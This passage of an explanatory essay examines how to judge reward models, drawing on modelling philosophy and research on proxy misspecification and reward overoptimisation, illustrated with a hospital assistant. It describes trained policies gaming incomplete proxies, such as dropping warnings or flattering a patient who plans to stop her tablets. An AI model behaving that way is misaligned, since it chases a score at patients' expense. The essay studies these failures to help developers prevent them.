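### One bad value that spoils the rest

Khosrowi describes the opposite problem. If the traders in a simulated stock market have a wildly implausible appetite for risk, the model may be useless for any purpose, even if everything else about them, including their learning speed, is exactly right.

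With ten equally weighted features, nine exact matches and one bad value give a score of 9/(9 + 1 + 1), or 0.82. The economists could give the appetite for risk a weight of 9, which lowers the score to 9/(9 + 9 + 9), or 0.33. But a model that got only the appetite for risk right would also score 0.33. No set of independent weights can make a correct learning speed count only if the appetite for risk is correct too.

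### Judging the model as a whole

In *Concrete Models and Holistic Modelling*, the philosopher Wei Fang (2016) treats a model and its target as two organised wholes and asks how well one fits the other overall. Fang concludes that adding up features is the wrong approach.

*Holistic Modeling* bases its argument on the model of gas exchange in leaves. In that model, the rate of photosynthesis depends on how easily water vapour passes through the leaf's pores, and the level of carbon dioxide inside the leaf depends on both. Fang argues that anyone who gives the pores a high weight must therefore give photosynthesis a high weight, then carbon dioxide, and so on until every feature has a high weight.

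This seems hasty. A researcher who only wants to know how much water a leaf loses needs a model that gets the pores right, and perhaps whatever controls them, but she can ignore the pores' effects on photosynthesis. The dependence between features gives her a reason to care about what causes the feature she is studying, but not about everything that feature affects.

Fang's description of how scientists test such a model is more persuasive. They guess values for all the adjustable numbers, then change them until no further change improves the fit between the predicted and observed patterns. The result is a verdict on the whole set of equations.

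A defender of Weisberg could count the whole structure as one feature, but Fang replies that this amounts to accepting the holistic view. Using compound features also moves the defender toward that view if modellers have to keep making them larger.

But a verdict on the whole model doesn't show where a fault lies. *Holistic Modeling* itself describes scientists adding and removing features and testing again when a model fails. The hospital can judge its reward model as a whole by training an assistant on it and asking patients about the answers. If the patients are unhappy, tests of single features help the developers find what to fix.

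### What happens to a feature that the proxy omits

Weisberg's formula subtracts a fixed amount for a missed feature, but training can make the damage grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this with a mathematical model of a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

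- the person always prefers more of each attribute;
- resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them;
- each attribute has a minimum;
- the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

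As an example with two attributes, suppose the hospital limits answers to 100 words, which the assistant divides between explanation and warnings. An answer's value to patients is the square root of the number of words of explanation plus the square root of the number of words of warning, so each extra word of either kind adds less than the last. The reward model counts only the explanation.

| Words of explanation | Words of warning | Reward model's score | Value to patients |
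|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

Training helps patients at first, because the original answers explained too little. After the halfway point, further training harms them, although the score keeps rising at the same rate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an omitted attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, but their second theorem covers the cases where it is. If pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason, because each gain in the favoured attributes is worth less while the sacrifices continue. In the table, the value stops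 falling at 10 only because an answer can't contain fewer than zero words of warning.

### Nine features out of ten

Suppose answers cover ten topics with 10 words each, and patients again value each topic at the square root of its word count, for a total of 31.6. A reward model scores nine of the topics exactly as patients value them and gives no credit for the tenth. After training, the assistant writes about 11 words on each of the nine and nothing on the tenth, which gives patients a total value of 30.0, about 5% less than before.

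But if the tenth topic is when to call an ambulance, leaving it out could make patients lose a further 20 points on average, and the value would fall to 10. The reward model, the assistant's answers and the score on Weisberg's formula with equal weights (9/10, or 0.90) are the same in both cases.

The developers could give the ambulance topic a much higher weight if they thought of it. A feature they have overlooked is not on their list and has no weight.

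The theorem may overstate the danger, because features do not always compete. A clearer answer can also be kinder, and an assistant with room to write more can improve both its explanations and its warnings. Developers also rarely train until the score reaches its maximum. The theorem describes the end result of such training, but not how soon training reaches it or how much good the training does before then.

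Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If answers start with 4 words of explanation and 50 of warning, and the warnings must stay as they are, training can use the 46 spare words only for explanation, which raises the value from 9.1 to 14.1. But it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always rewards the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. With 4 words of explanation and 96 of warning, another word of explanation adds about 0.25 points and another word of warning about 0.05, so the proxy should reward explanation. Once explanation passes 50 words, the proxy should reward warnings instead. This reliably helps only if the robot wastes nothing and acts slowly enough for people to keep updating the proxy.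 In the worst case, where the robot gives up a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the best choice is to switch the robot off at once.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall in language models. In place of people, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

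They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the policy's answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R follows one formula when the policy picks the best of n drafts and another when it learns by reinforcement:

Best of n: R = d(α - βd)

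Reinforcement learning: R = d(α - β log d)

In the first formula, the gain starts at zero, grows at a rate initially set by α, and then shrinks as the β term grows. It peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. The divergence for the best of n drafts is log n - (n - 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 drafts. With 60,000 drafts, the gold score would fall to 1.16.

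Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts and then tested it on up to 60,000. The agreement is therefore more convincing than it would be if they had fitted the formula afterwards.

Larger reward models and more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy so hard that the true objective suffers. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

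Ordinary noise can't explain the whole pattern. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of the true value and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then be only 1 point better on average. The gains will be smaller than the developers expect, but higher-scoring answers will still be better on average. For the true value to fall, the errors must be of another kind, such as a few bad answers with very high scores.

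The main weakness of the experiment is that it used a language model in place of people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. That is a sensible substitute, but a small model's errors in imitating a large model may differ from its errors in imitating a patient.

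### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that developers allow. If the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed:

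σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and min means the smaller of the two quantities.

The limit from data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. At best, the policy can pick the top answer among the relevant ones that people compared. On average, the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with N. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

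Aouad and colleagues conclude that the limit on drift should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit wastes information the developers paid for, and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached by using it to pick the best of up to 8,192 drafts. With noise-free labels and the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

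The evidence that gains grow slowly is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the same test. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M did slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy. They reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy instead of training a new one, and left tests with real people to future work.

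*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), another theoretical paper on selection from a large set of outcomes, gives a reason to take the risk of a steep fall seriously. According to Aouad and colleagues, it finds that an agent optimising a consequentialist objective performs catastrophically with high probability.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

The hospital has no gold model, so it would probably choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. That accuracy is a verdict on the whole model, but not on whether the model suits the hospital's intended use.

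*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with the results of using them, both to pick the best of several drafts and to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. It classes nine strong reward models as "on policy", meaning roughly that they are closely related to the policy they trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score. Across the nine, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about -0.26, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

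Benchmark accuracy was a better guide to picking drafts, with a correlation of about 0.71, but the correlation drops to about 0.35 without the worst reward model. The benchmark is apparently useful for identifying a poor reward model for this purpose, but less useful for choosing the best of the good ones.

Other studies also found weak links. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can match the preferences of particular users. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with how well they picked drafts and 0.37 with their results in PPO training. For two rival benchmarks, neither correlation exceeded 0.14. These figures could come from a comparison of as few as six reward models, in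 which case a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

The link is weak partly because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose patients value answers A, B and C at 9, 8 and 6, and the assistant starts by giving each equally often, for an average value of 7.67. One reward model scores the answers 0.03, 0.01 and 0, which puts every pair in the right order. Another scores them 3, 0 and 1, which puts B and C in the wrong order.

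With the standard drift penalty at a strength of 1, the accurate model hardly changes the assistant, which still gives each answer about a third of the time, and the average value rises to 7.68. The less accurate model leads the assistant to give A 84% of the time, and the average value rises to 8.62.

The developers could fix the problem in this example by multiplying all the accurate model's scores by 100. That would be riskier if the scores were close together only for answers that the assistant often writes, because it would also magnify any large errors on unusual answers. Developers can't detect either problem from a benchmark that reports only the share of pairs in the right order.

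### When a new signal changes the balance

A reward model that works well alone can also fail when developers combine it with something else. Suppose a patient tells the hospital's assistant that she plans to stop taking her tablets. A careful answer explains why this is unsafe, and a flattering one praises her for taking charge of her health. The reward model gives the careful answer a score of 3 and the flattering one a score of 1.

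The hospital then decides to include patients' thumbs-up ratings. Among patients who rate such answers, 40% approve of the careful answer and 90% of the flattering one. If w is the weight of the ratings, the totals are:

Careful: 3 + 0.4w

Flattering: 1 + 0.9w

The flattering answer has the higher total once w is above 4, but smaller values of w already make it more likely. With a drift penalty of strength 1 and both answers equally likely before training, training on the reward model alone makes the careful answer about 7.4 times as likely as the flattering one. With w = 3, the careful answer still has the higher total but is only about 1.6 times as likely.

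The original reward model hasn't changed and would still pass every test it passed before. The ratings may also be a fair record of what patients liked at the time. The fault is in how much each signal counts in the total, so the developers have to test the combination they will use in training.

### Totals and minimum requirements

A weighted total lets a strength in one feature make up for a weakness in another, whereas minimum requirements do not. Suppose the hospital must choose between two reward models with these test results.

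| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sources detected | 60% | 99% |
| Pairs of answers in the right order | 98% | 80% |
| Agreement with nurses about tact | 97% | 73% |
| Average | 85% | 84% |

X has the higher average score but falls short of a 95% minimum for detecting invented sources. If the hospital only wants to choose among drafts, and a pharmacist checks every citation, X is probably the better choice, because the pharmacist can catch what it misses. The minimum makes more sense for training an assistant, because training could teach the assistant to produce the kinds of invented source that X fails to detect, and better tact would not make up for them.

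A total score is defensible when gains in one feature compensate for losses in another at a rate developers know, and when no single failure would ruin the result. In the lake example, a minimum standard for each stream would reject the model that predicts the total exactly, which would be a mistake if the streams never change.

Minimum requirements suit features that can make everything else worthless, like the simulated traders' appetite for risk, and features that training would otherwise sacrifice. If the hospital requires at least 25 words of warning in its 100-word answers, training with a reward model that counts only explanation will produce answers with a value of 13.7 instead of 10. However, a 26th word of warning earns no reward, so the developers have to set the minimum close to the amount patients need. If the check only counts words, making the warning useful earns no reward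 either.

Too many minimum requirements can lead developers to reject good models. If a good reward model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests by chance alone, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

The hospital could set minimum scores for the few features whose failure nothing else can make up for, then use the total score to choose among the reward models that pass. But the minimums cover only those features, so people still have to read the trained assistant's complete answers.
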